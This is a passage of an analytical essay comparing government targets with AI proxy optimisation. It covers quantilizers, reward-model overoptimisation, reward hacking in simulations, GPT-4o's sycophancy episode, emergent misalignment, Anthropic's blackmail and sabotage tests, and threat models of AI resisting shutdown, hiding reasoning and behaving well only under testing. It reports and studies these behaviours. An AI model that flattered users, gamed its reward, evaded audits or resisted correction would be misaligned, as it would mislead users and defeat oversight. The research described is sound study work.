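If most of the harm comes from the last stretch of optimisation, an obvious remedy is to stop before it. Cross and colleagues recommend AI designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer might choose at random from the top 1 percent of the options that people would ordinarily consider, rather than choosing the option with the highest score. In the clinic example, picking at random from the top 2.4 percent gives an average quality of 2.3, while picking from the top 0.1 percent gives 0.1.

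Choosing at random from the top 1 percent of plans limits the danger even if the proxy is badly wrong. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would be disastrous. Even if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1 percent, the system has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking one. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan might pick a disastrous one every time.

But a system that made 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, would have a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. The protection also depends on ordinary options being fairly safe, which is doubtful when a system faces decisions that no person has made. And a quantilizer gives up some of the best options, so a company that used one might lose business to a competitor that didn't.

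With heavy-tailed errors, a safe quantilizer might hardly be selective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for errors with very heavy tails. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent can do more harm than good. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few of the social statistics that governments use have a correlation close to that. With normally distributed errors, the limits are much looser.

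Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the missing features constant while the machine improves the rest. From (3, 3), this would stop Neth's planner at 3.58, a clear improvement. They also suggest that people keep revising the proxy. They prove that this raises value if the proxy contains the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use, the machine doesn't waste resources, and people step in often compared with how fast the machine changes the world. If the machine could waste resources, it might destroy much of a missing feature for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

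Neth replies that these remedies require people to measure what they had left out as too hard to measure. He would rather they maximise the best available proxy, stop when life starts getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. This is less demanding because they need to know only whether life is getting better or worse, not by how much. In his example, they would stop soon after happiness passed 3.58.

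It can be hard to tell whether a policy has started to do harm. Some effects take years to appear, as with the Texas pupils whose lower earnings showed up only at 25. Life may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and people might then abandon a policy that was helping. Setting a limit in advance, as Maier and colleagues propose, avoids waiting for signs of harm. But if nobody knows where the breaking point is, the limit may be set beyond it, and a very cautious limit would give up benefits that might have been safe.

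Someone must also be able and willing to stop pursuing the target. Officials may have legal or political reasons to keep a failing target, and China's government intensified the Great Leap Forward after its defence minister criticised it. An AI system would have to let people switch it off, but a system that maximises a proxy may have a reason to resist. Neth still thinks solving this problem is probably easier than writing a proxy that never fails.

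## What happens to other values when AI is trained on a proxy

AI developers can test these models by experiment. They can train a system on a proxy while measuring something broader, then repeat the training with more pressure on the proxy, which no government could do with a national target. The score from a reward model is among the proxies developers have studied most.

### How a reward model works

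Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers, as OpenAI says it does (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model then writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer.

The reward model gives each answer a score. If one answer leads another by s points, the usual formula for the chance that a person will prefer it is:

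chance = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Two answers with the same score each have a 50 percent chance. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 percent.

Developers can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes several answers and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly adjust the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods favour whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. If the people who made the choices slightly preferred long answers, for example, training may produce very long ones.

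Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It supplied the choices on which they trained other reward models, and those served as proxies. As they pushed harder on a proxy, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve describes the gold score:

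R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start.

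The gold score also came from a model, so the experiment shows two models' scores diverging, which is not quite the same as showing a loss to people. The pattern doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits the results of methods that train directly on people's choices, with GPT-4's judgements as the broader measure. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

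The peak is still difficult to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which studies how much overoptimisation limits the performance developers can achieve, notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

### When a correlated proxy comes apart

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied chatbots too, but also the kind of target that a city or a hospital might set. They defined the problem in terms of correlation:

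- **Proxy.** A measure counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with what the designer really wants, across the situations and actions that occur under some baseline behaviour. For traffic, the baseline could be ordinary human driving.
- **Reward hacking.** This occurs when a system trained on the proxy does worse than the baseline, judged by what the designer really wants.

The definition requires a correlation, which excludes measures that were never related to the goal. It also compares the result with the baseline, so a system that improves things slightly isn't reward hacking, even if the correlation has vanished. The definition also explains how a sensible proxy can fail. A correlation calculated from ordinary driving leaves out things drivers rarely do, such as stopping indefinitely on a motorway ramp.

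Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings where they could calculate a "true" score and keep it out of the training:

- **Traffic.** A few self-driving cars regulate the traffic around them. The true goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. The trained cars blocked the ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps was stuck.
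- **Pandemic.** The system sets the level of lockdown in a simulated outbreak of COVID-19. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- **Blood sugar.** The system gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true goal is their health, but the proxy puts more weight on saving money on insulin.
- **Chatbot.** A small reward model supplies the proxy, and a larger one supplies the true score.
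- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants on a simple grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

In all five, the proxy and the true score were positively correlated under the baseline behaviour. The table shows the true scores after training. Higher is better, so −1 is better than −2. The traffic and blood sugar scores are in thousands.

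| Setting | Baseline | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty | Trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone always produced a worse result than the baseline. The traffic score, which counts travel time, became 25 times worse, and the blood sugar score became 8 times worse. The tomato robot exploited a flaw in the measurement, since the plants only looked watered. In the traffic simulation, two real outcomes diverged, as average speed rose while journeys got much longer.

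These results show how badly a proxy can fail, but not how often. Other researchers had already used the traffic, pandemic and blood sugar simulations as examples of reward hacking, so it is no surprise that the proxies failed again in all of them.

### A penalty for unfamiliar situations

The systems mostly failed by finding situations that almost never arose under the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the proxy score when a system strayed from familiar situations, which limits optimisation in much the same spirit as a quantilizer. They proved that the true score improves by at least this much:

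gain in true score ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D))

The gains are in standard deviations under the baseline, r is the correlation between the proxy and the true score, and D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the system has moved from the baseline. Suppose r is 0.8 and the system raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true score must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If the same gain takes a D of 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

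Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but they base it on KL divergence, which penalizes a shift toward rare situations less. Suppose a system spends half its time in a situation that takes up one moment in 1,000 under the baseline. The KL divergence is 2.8, and the square root of D is 16. If the situation is a thousand times rarer under the baseline, the KL divergence rises only to 6.2, while the square root of D rises to 500.

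Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise the situations a system reaches, whereas the usual penalty applies only to its actions. A system that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the baseline, but the small differences add up until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. In that simulation, penalising actions alone gave slightly worse results than the baseline.

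With the new penalty, every system beat its baseline. In the traffic and blood sugar simulations, the systems achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true score. In the pandemic simulation, they achieved only 11 percent. The best strategies there may have differed greatly from the baseline, in which case the penalty would have blocked useful departures from it along with harmful ones.

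The table makes the remedy look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of penalty and reported the one with the best true score, but a developer who can't measure the true score can't choose that way. Their theorem suggests a strength, but using it requires estimating the correlation. For the chatbot, the new penalty beat the usual one only narrowly, 16.94 to 16.81. They didn't train a chatbot on the larger reward model because they found that training with enough pressure could exploit it too.

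### A chatbot trained on its users' approval

OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users in training. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

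OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum that quotes the statement. OpenAI later added that a new training signal based on thumbs ratings had helped to weaken the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

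The ratings were probably sincere, since people often enjoy flattery. But a thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at that moment, not whether the answer was honest or whether following it turned out well. This is a clear case of approval and honesty diverging in a product that people were using. It is weaker evidence of harm, because OpenAI described how the model behaved but not what happened to its users.

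OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because the flattery was obvious and it still had the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training and add more safeguards for honesty. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a subtler fault could have affected many of them before anyone noticed.

### Whether bad behaviour spreads

The five simulations treat each value as a separate quantity, so training can lower one while raising another. Language models may work differently because they learn from human writing. For example, characters in that writing who sabotage their colleagues also tend to lie, so training a model to do either may make the other more likely.

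In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned to act maliciously toward users, not just to write bad code.

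*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced this result and extended it to bad advice. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of several fields made it misbehave broadly, and more than insecure code had. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than cartoonish ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. This is worrying because a developer checking the training data is more likely to miss subtle errors. However, fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model's good behaviour.

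The spread is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before any bad training helped predict how well-behaved its answer would be afterwards. They also looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less broad harm, but had no clear success.

### Whether good behaviour spreads

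*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the opposite effect. It describes tests in which the AI company Anthropic put its Claude models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often one model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

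| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

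Good examples alone helped surprisingly little. Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing examples by their scores from Anthropic's reward model, which worked even less well. They think these scores were a poor measure of how an AI should behave in such situations.

In the advice conversations, unlike in the test, the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised them. Much of the conversations' effect came from one step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

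Anthropic also ran automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on situations like the test didn't improve the audit results, much as coaching for the Texas exam did little for reading scores on the national test. The model trained on advice conversations did best on the audits. The same contrast appeared in a released product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained that way.

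In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the good behaviour depended partly on the name Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, and models trained on the documents answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

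*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more evidence that safety training can carry over. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train models out of ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents pushed directly on safety benchmarks, which might be expected to open a reporting gap. Yet their best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, so the study is weaker evidence about values that nobody has a test for.

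Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic by the end of 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

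Both findings from Anthropic can be right, since good behaviour can spread but developers can't rely on it to do so. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that worked well, but only after many rounds of revising the data, and their more obvious attempts barely helped. They mostly tested older and smaller models, and they warn that the methods may be less effective on more capable ones.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model that suggests one reason for the mixed results. A trainer corrects an agent's behaviour in some situations, and the agent adjusts its general preferences in response. If those preferences can take any form, the agent can obey in the trained situations and behave as before everywhere else. If they are simpler, such as one level of caution for all situations, a few corrections change the agent's behaviour generally. The trainer may then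 do best to overcorrect. For instance, training a reckless employee to be extremely careful in a few cases might make them reasonably careful in the rest.

### What links inside a model imply about the world

If traits are strongly linked inside a model, training on a few good ones could also produce others, and developers wouldn't need to list everything people care about. An AI would then be less likely to end up with the incomplete values that the fragility argument assumes. But the insecure code experiment shows that such links can also do harm, because training that rewards one kind of bad behaviour, even by accident, may produce several others.

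Values that are linked inside a model can still conflict in the world. If a hospital has ten free beds and twelve patients who need one, an AI that has learned to value every patient's health still has to leave two waiting. In other cases, links in the world can protect a value that an AI lacks. An AI trained only to shorten waits in English emergency departments might save lives without valuing them, because shorter waits helped patients survive.

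Nobody yet knows how well the links between a model's values persist under strong training pressure. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it favoured the same changes. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in training that encourages this. A harder test would be to give a well-behaved model that kind of training, then audit whether it also became less honest or less kind.

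Those audits may get harder. Researchers often look for hidden problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

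## How far the policy cases carry over to AI

Developers have experimented on AI models like these for only a few years, but governments have pursued targets for generations. Whether the governments' record is a good guide to a much more powerful AI depends on the exact claim in the fragility of value argument.

### The argument, and the part that policy can test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He didn't set it out step by step, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

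1. Some values are so important that a future without any one of them would be worth almost nothing.
2. An agent built without one of these values won't acquire it just by becoming more intelligent.
3. Pursuing the other values won't keep up the one that is missing.
4. The agent is powerful enough to shape the whole future, and nobody can correct it.
5. Therefore, if the agent lacks even one of these values, the future will be worth almost nothing.

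Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with three imaginary minds. One has nearly every human value but never gets bored, so it replays a single excellent experience forever. Another wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. The third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He doesn't think every value matters this much, and in another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness highest.

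The original essay mostly assumes that the agent is powerful. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, explicitly states the assumption that superintelligent AIs would take over the world and then pursue their goals as hard as they could.

Policy evidence can test the claim that pursuing some values won't preserve another. Yudkowsky's reason is that valuable things exist only because someone who values them acts to create them. Policy evidence can't settle whether an endlessly repetitive future would be worthless, and no government has ever been permanently beyond correction.

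The claim is false as a general rule about targets. Science scores rose in India even though nobody paid the teachers for science results. Infant deaths also fell by nearly half among Kenyan families who received cash with no instruction to spend it on infant survival.

The argument may still hold despite these cases, because a value left out of the target may last only as long as it is useful. Yudkowsky considers the objection that any successful mind would need something like boredom, since it has to try new things to learn. He replies that most minds would explore only as much as was useful to them, then repeat the best option they had found.

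For example, suppose an agent will live for 1,000 days and wants only tasty meals. Each new dish has a random quality between 0 and 1, and the agent decides in advance to try n dishes, one a day, before settling on the best. The dishes it tries have an average quality of 0.5, and the best of them has an expected quality of n/(n + 1). The expected total is:

0.5n + (1,000 − n) × n/(n + 1)

The total is highest when the agent tries about 44 dishes and eats the same one for the other 956 days. If it lived for a million days, it would try about 1,413 dishes and repeat its favourite 99.9 percent of the time. So the agent's life has some variety because variety is useful, but much less than a person would want.

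### Goodhart's curse

In the 2009 argument, the agent's goal leaves something out. Yudkowsky later described a problem that can arise even when the goal leaves nothing out but contains errors. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that an agent pushing hard on a proxy will tend to seek out the places where the proxy is too high. The agent doesn't have to be malicious to do this, because those places have the best scores.

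Part of the idea comes from decision theory. Suppose an agent is choosing among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and its estimates of them have normal errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, but the agent knows much less about them, so its errors have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average. Yet if the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, it has about a 90 percent chance of losing money, because it will probably overestimate at least one of the losing actions by enough to rank it first. With fifty actions of each kind, it is almost certain to choose a bad one. This is why Arbital expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more powerful and can search through more options.

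The curse doesn't always apply, since strict selection still helps when the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the goal. Arbital says nobody has yet convincingly worked out the exact conditions, but it offers a comparison of two AIs as a clue. An AI that maximised smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces and no happiness, whereas one that maximised people's real happiness would also produce more smiles than usual. Schools show the same asymmetry, since good teaching raises test scores but schools can also raise them without it.

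Yudkowsky himself now relies less on the older argument. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes little use of it because developers are "not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects an AI to learn goals that look roughly right in training but whose maximum lies far from anything the developers wanted. If so, the most relevant policy cases are measures that failed in ways their designers hadn't foreseen, such as New York's death rates for heart surgeons, rather than accurate measures that left something out.

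### Why the divergence should be bad

Even if a proxy and the true goal come apart, it doesn't follow that people will be worse off. The researcher Stuart Armstrong raised this point with what he called the reverse Goodhart problem. Let U be the proxy and V the true goal, and define a third goal:

V′ = 2U − V

In ordinary conditions U and V are about equal, so V′ is about equal to them too. Suppose all three start at 10, and strong pressure then raises U to 20 while V falls to 6. V′ rises to 2 × 20 − 6, or 34. The policy would disappoint someone whose true goal was V but please someone whose true goal was V′. Every goal that suffers when U is pushed has a counterpart like V′ that does better than expected.

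V′ is an artificial goal, but Armstrong also gives a natural one. Someone who wants the highest total welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off people as a proxy. Any benefit to everyone else would then add to total welfare without raising the proxy. Something similar may have happened in Kenya, where infant deaths fell by more than expected from their usual link with income.

So pessimists need a reason to think that human values in particular will lose out. One reason is that values often compete for scarce resources. Carlsmith describes another, called extremal failure, in a separate essay. A powerful optimiser could create situations so unusual that the proxy no longer had any connection with what people want, and the situation it chose would be no better than a random one. Carlsmith points out that this isn't a proof, because someone still has to explain when and why the connection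 would break down.

The same reasoning seems to apply to people. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standards, a future built to their taste would be nearly worthless. The economist Robin Hanson makes the related objection that our descendants' values may differ greatly from ours. Either small differences in values are less dangerous than the argument implies, or giving almost any person complete control of the future would be a disaster. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than random, although he notes that AIs may differ from us much more than we differ from one another.

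He also thinks some goals would avoid the problem. An AI that cared even a little about what people want might leave them enough to live well. But he worries that this niceness might have to be nearly perfect if an AI pursued it to the extreme.

### Whether the links between values would hold

The best case for optimism is that people have two separate protections, and disaster requires both to fail. The first is that many of the things people value share causes, so pushing on one often improves others. Healthy children learn more, and people who read well can learn other subjects, find better jobs and look after their families. For an AI aiming to improve one of these things, the easiest way would often be to improve a shared cause. The second is that when a target does cause harm, people usually notice and change it, as South Carolina did by revising its school ratings.

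The links between values and the ability to correct an AI would probably not fail independently, because an AI capable enough to get around the links may also be capable enough to avoid correction. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail 1 percent of the time. The actual chance is probably higher.

Pessimists reply that the links only reflect how people produce things today. Sex led to children until people invented reliable contraception. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), a summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives contraception as one example of how hard it is to predict what a mind will want outside the conditions that shaped it. Teachers who want better test results have to help pupils learn, unless they cheat, and most governments need healthy workers. Better technology could remove either constraint, for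 instance by automating the work.

But a stronger optimiser also finds more ways to help. If it discovers a cheap vaccine that keeps workers healthy, their children may benefit too. It will use whichever method raises its target most, and that method need not be harmful. Still, the more methods it has to choose from, the less it needs to use one that happens to serve other values. The optimists therefore have a stronger case about the next modest push on a target than about an AI with almost unlimited options.

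### Where an AI could be more dangerous than a ministry

**The range of available actions.** A Texas school that wanted a better rating could teach its weak pupils or reclassify them as disabled, and had few other choices. A powerful AI could examine thousands of plans, including some that no person would think of. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to face unfamiliar situations constantly because it has more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it thoroughly at that level. This plan is sensible, but it depends on developers knowing what the AI can do. Many of today's systems have fewer options than a ministry, since a chatbot can't raise taxes or send in the police, but the difference shrinks as companies give AI agents access to computers and money.

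Teachers, doctors and officials who care about the real goal often reduce the harm from a bad target, as local officials did during China's famine. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why this matters by comparing an AI's reward to a contract, which can almost never cover every situation. For example, a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, and the contract doesn't mention hurricanes. If a hurricane destroys the crop, both sides understand that the deal has changed, because law and custom supply the missing terms.

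An AI trained only on a reward has no such background to draw on. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system drove in circles hitting the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call badly specified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and want researchers to build AI that can fill in the gaps as people do.

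In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a teacher who got no satisfaction from her work would do no untested teaching unless it made the tested teaching easier. An AI that cared only about test scores would do the same. If AI systems replaced teachers and officials, they would also replace the people who now refuse to follow a bad target to the letter.

**Influence over the measure.** Some Chicago teachers changed pupils' answers because it was easier than improving their reading. An AI may have even more control over how people judge it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a hypothetical AI that is rewarded for positive human feedback and kidnaps people to get it. The flattering version of ChatGPT was a much milder example. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that a robot might withhold information if it expected people to change its reward.

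Audits may also work less well on AI. Chicago's retest exposed the cheating because the teachers couldn't touch the answer sheets and the pupils had no reason to pretend. When developers test an AI, the answers come from the system under suspicion. Carlsmith is seriously worried that an AI could behave well in tests to mislead people about what it would do later.

### Where an AI could be safer

A ministry has to write down its target, and even South Carolina's unusually broad school rating combined only a few measures. Language models, by contrast, learn from a vast amount of human writing, which covers nearly everything people care about. Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. Developers may therefore be able to use a model's judgments instead of listing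 human values themselves. Barnett thinks this makes one part of alignment easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested.

Barnett says those researchers reply that they always expected AI to understand human values, and that the hard part is getting it to care about them. He agrees that these are different problems and claims progress only on describing the values. His point still matters because the imaginary minds in Yudkowsky's essay each lack a whole value, and a system that has learned from human writing is unlikely to overlook boredom or friendship completely.

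Goodhart's curse could still apply if an AI maximised its learned picture of human values. Arbital describes an AI that must learn what people value by studying their brains. While it is unsure, it listens when people object. Later it scans a brain, concludes that people want heroin most, and stops listening because it thinks it has nothing more to learn.

Carlsmith answers that developers shouldn't ask an AI to maximise such a picture. In his example, a program with a slightly odd idea of what a cat is can still recognise nearly all cats in unfamiliar photographs, but small errors in that idea would matter much more if it had to create the most catlike image possible. An AI could similarly use its idea of honesty to reject dishonest plans, without searching for the most honest plan imaginable. Carlsmith hasn't seen a good argument that small errors in this kind of rule would lead to catastrophe.

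This is probably the strongest reason to think AI could be safer than a ministry with a target. But the AI would still be pursuing a goal within its rules, and it might find a harmful plan that the rules don't exclude. Carlsmith acknowledges this risk. Texas schools did much the same when they began excusing weak pupils from exams after reclassifying them had stopped helping.

Romania's abortion ban lasted 23 years, whereas OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model after three days. Software is easier to correct than policy because developers can keep the previous version and test a new one in thousands of invented situations. They can also repeat a test from exactly the same starting point, while a government can't rerun events to find out what went wrong in a famine.

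AI can also do more harm before anyone corrects it, because it acts faster. An official who makes one harmful decision a week makes about 100 in two years, but an AI that makes 10,000 a day makes 30,000 in three days. Correction also works only while people remain in control. Carlsmith notes that developers who want to use very capable AI may at some point have to move it from situations where it couldn't seize power to ones where it could. If it fails then, they may not get another chance.

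A chatbot that its developers can withdraw is therefore probably safer than a ministry that pursues a single measure and punishes its critics. An AI that acts freely in the world, has been trained hard on a narrow reward and can resist correction would be much more dangerous than any ministry.

### Bias in the choice of cases

The published cases don't show how often targets do harm, because researchers are drawn to scandals and surprising results, such as the Great Leap Forward and the "Texas miracle". Few economists write about ordinary targets that were met without incident.

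There is also a bias in the other direction, because randomised trials often test policies that researchers helped to design. Muralidharan and Sundararaman, for example, avoided a pass mark, which a ministry working quickly might have chosen.

Governments also tend to stop policies that are going badly. Suppose a country starts 100 policies, and 20 of them do harm that grows each year. If it drops those 20 after two years, anyone who examines the remaining policies after ten years will find no harm. Even a record that includes the dropped policies will show only two years of damage. Such a record is a fair guide to an AI that people can switch off, because they would probably stop it early too, but it understates the danger of an AI that nobody can stop.

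Carlsmith also sees a bias among people who worry about alignment, who often treat each case of bad behaviour by an AI as a sign that the problem is hard but don't treat good behaviour as a sign that it is easy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is hard, and puts the chance of a serious incident this year at 80 percent if it is hard and 40 percent if it is easy. They should raise their estimate that alignment is hard to 67 percent if an incident happens, and lower it to 25 percent if the year passes without one. Likewise, anyone who counts China's famine as evidence for the fragility argument should count India's science scores as evidence against it.

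Neither case comes close to the extremes the argument is about. Romania nearly doubled its fertility rate for a year and China tripled its steel output, but Yudkowsky had in mind an agent able to use all the matter and energy it could ever reach. Moderate pressure can be a poor guide to what happens under much stronger pressure. In Neth's example, a researcher who watched only the first gains in happiness would have seen no loss of beauty.
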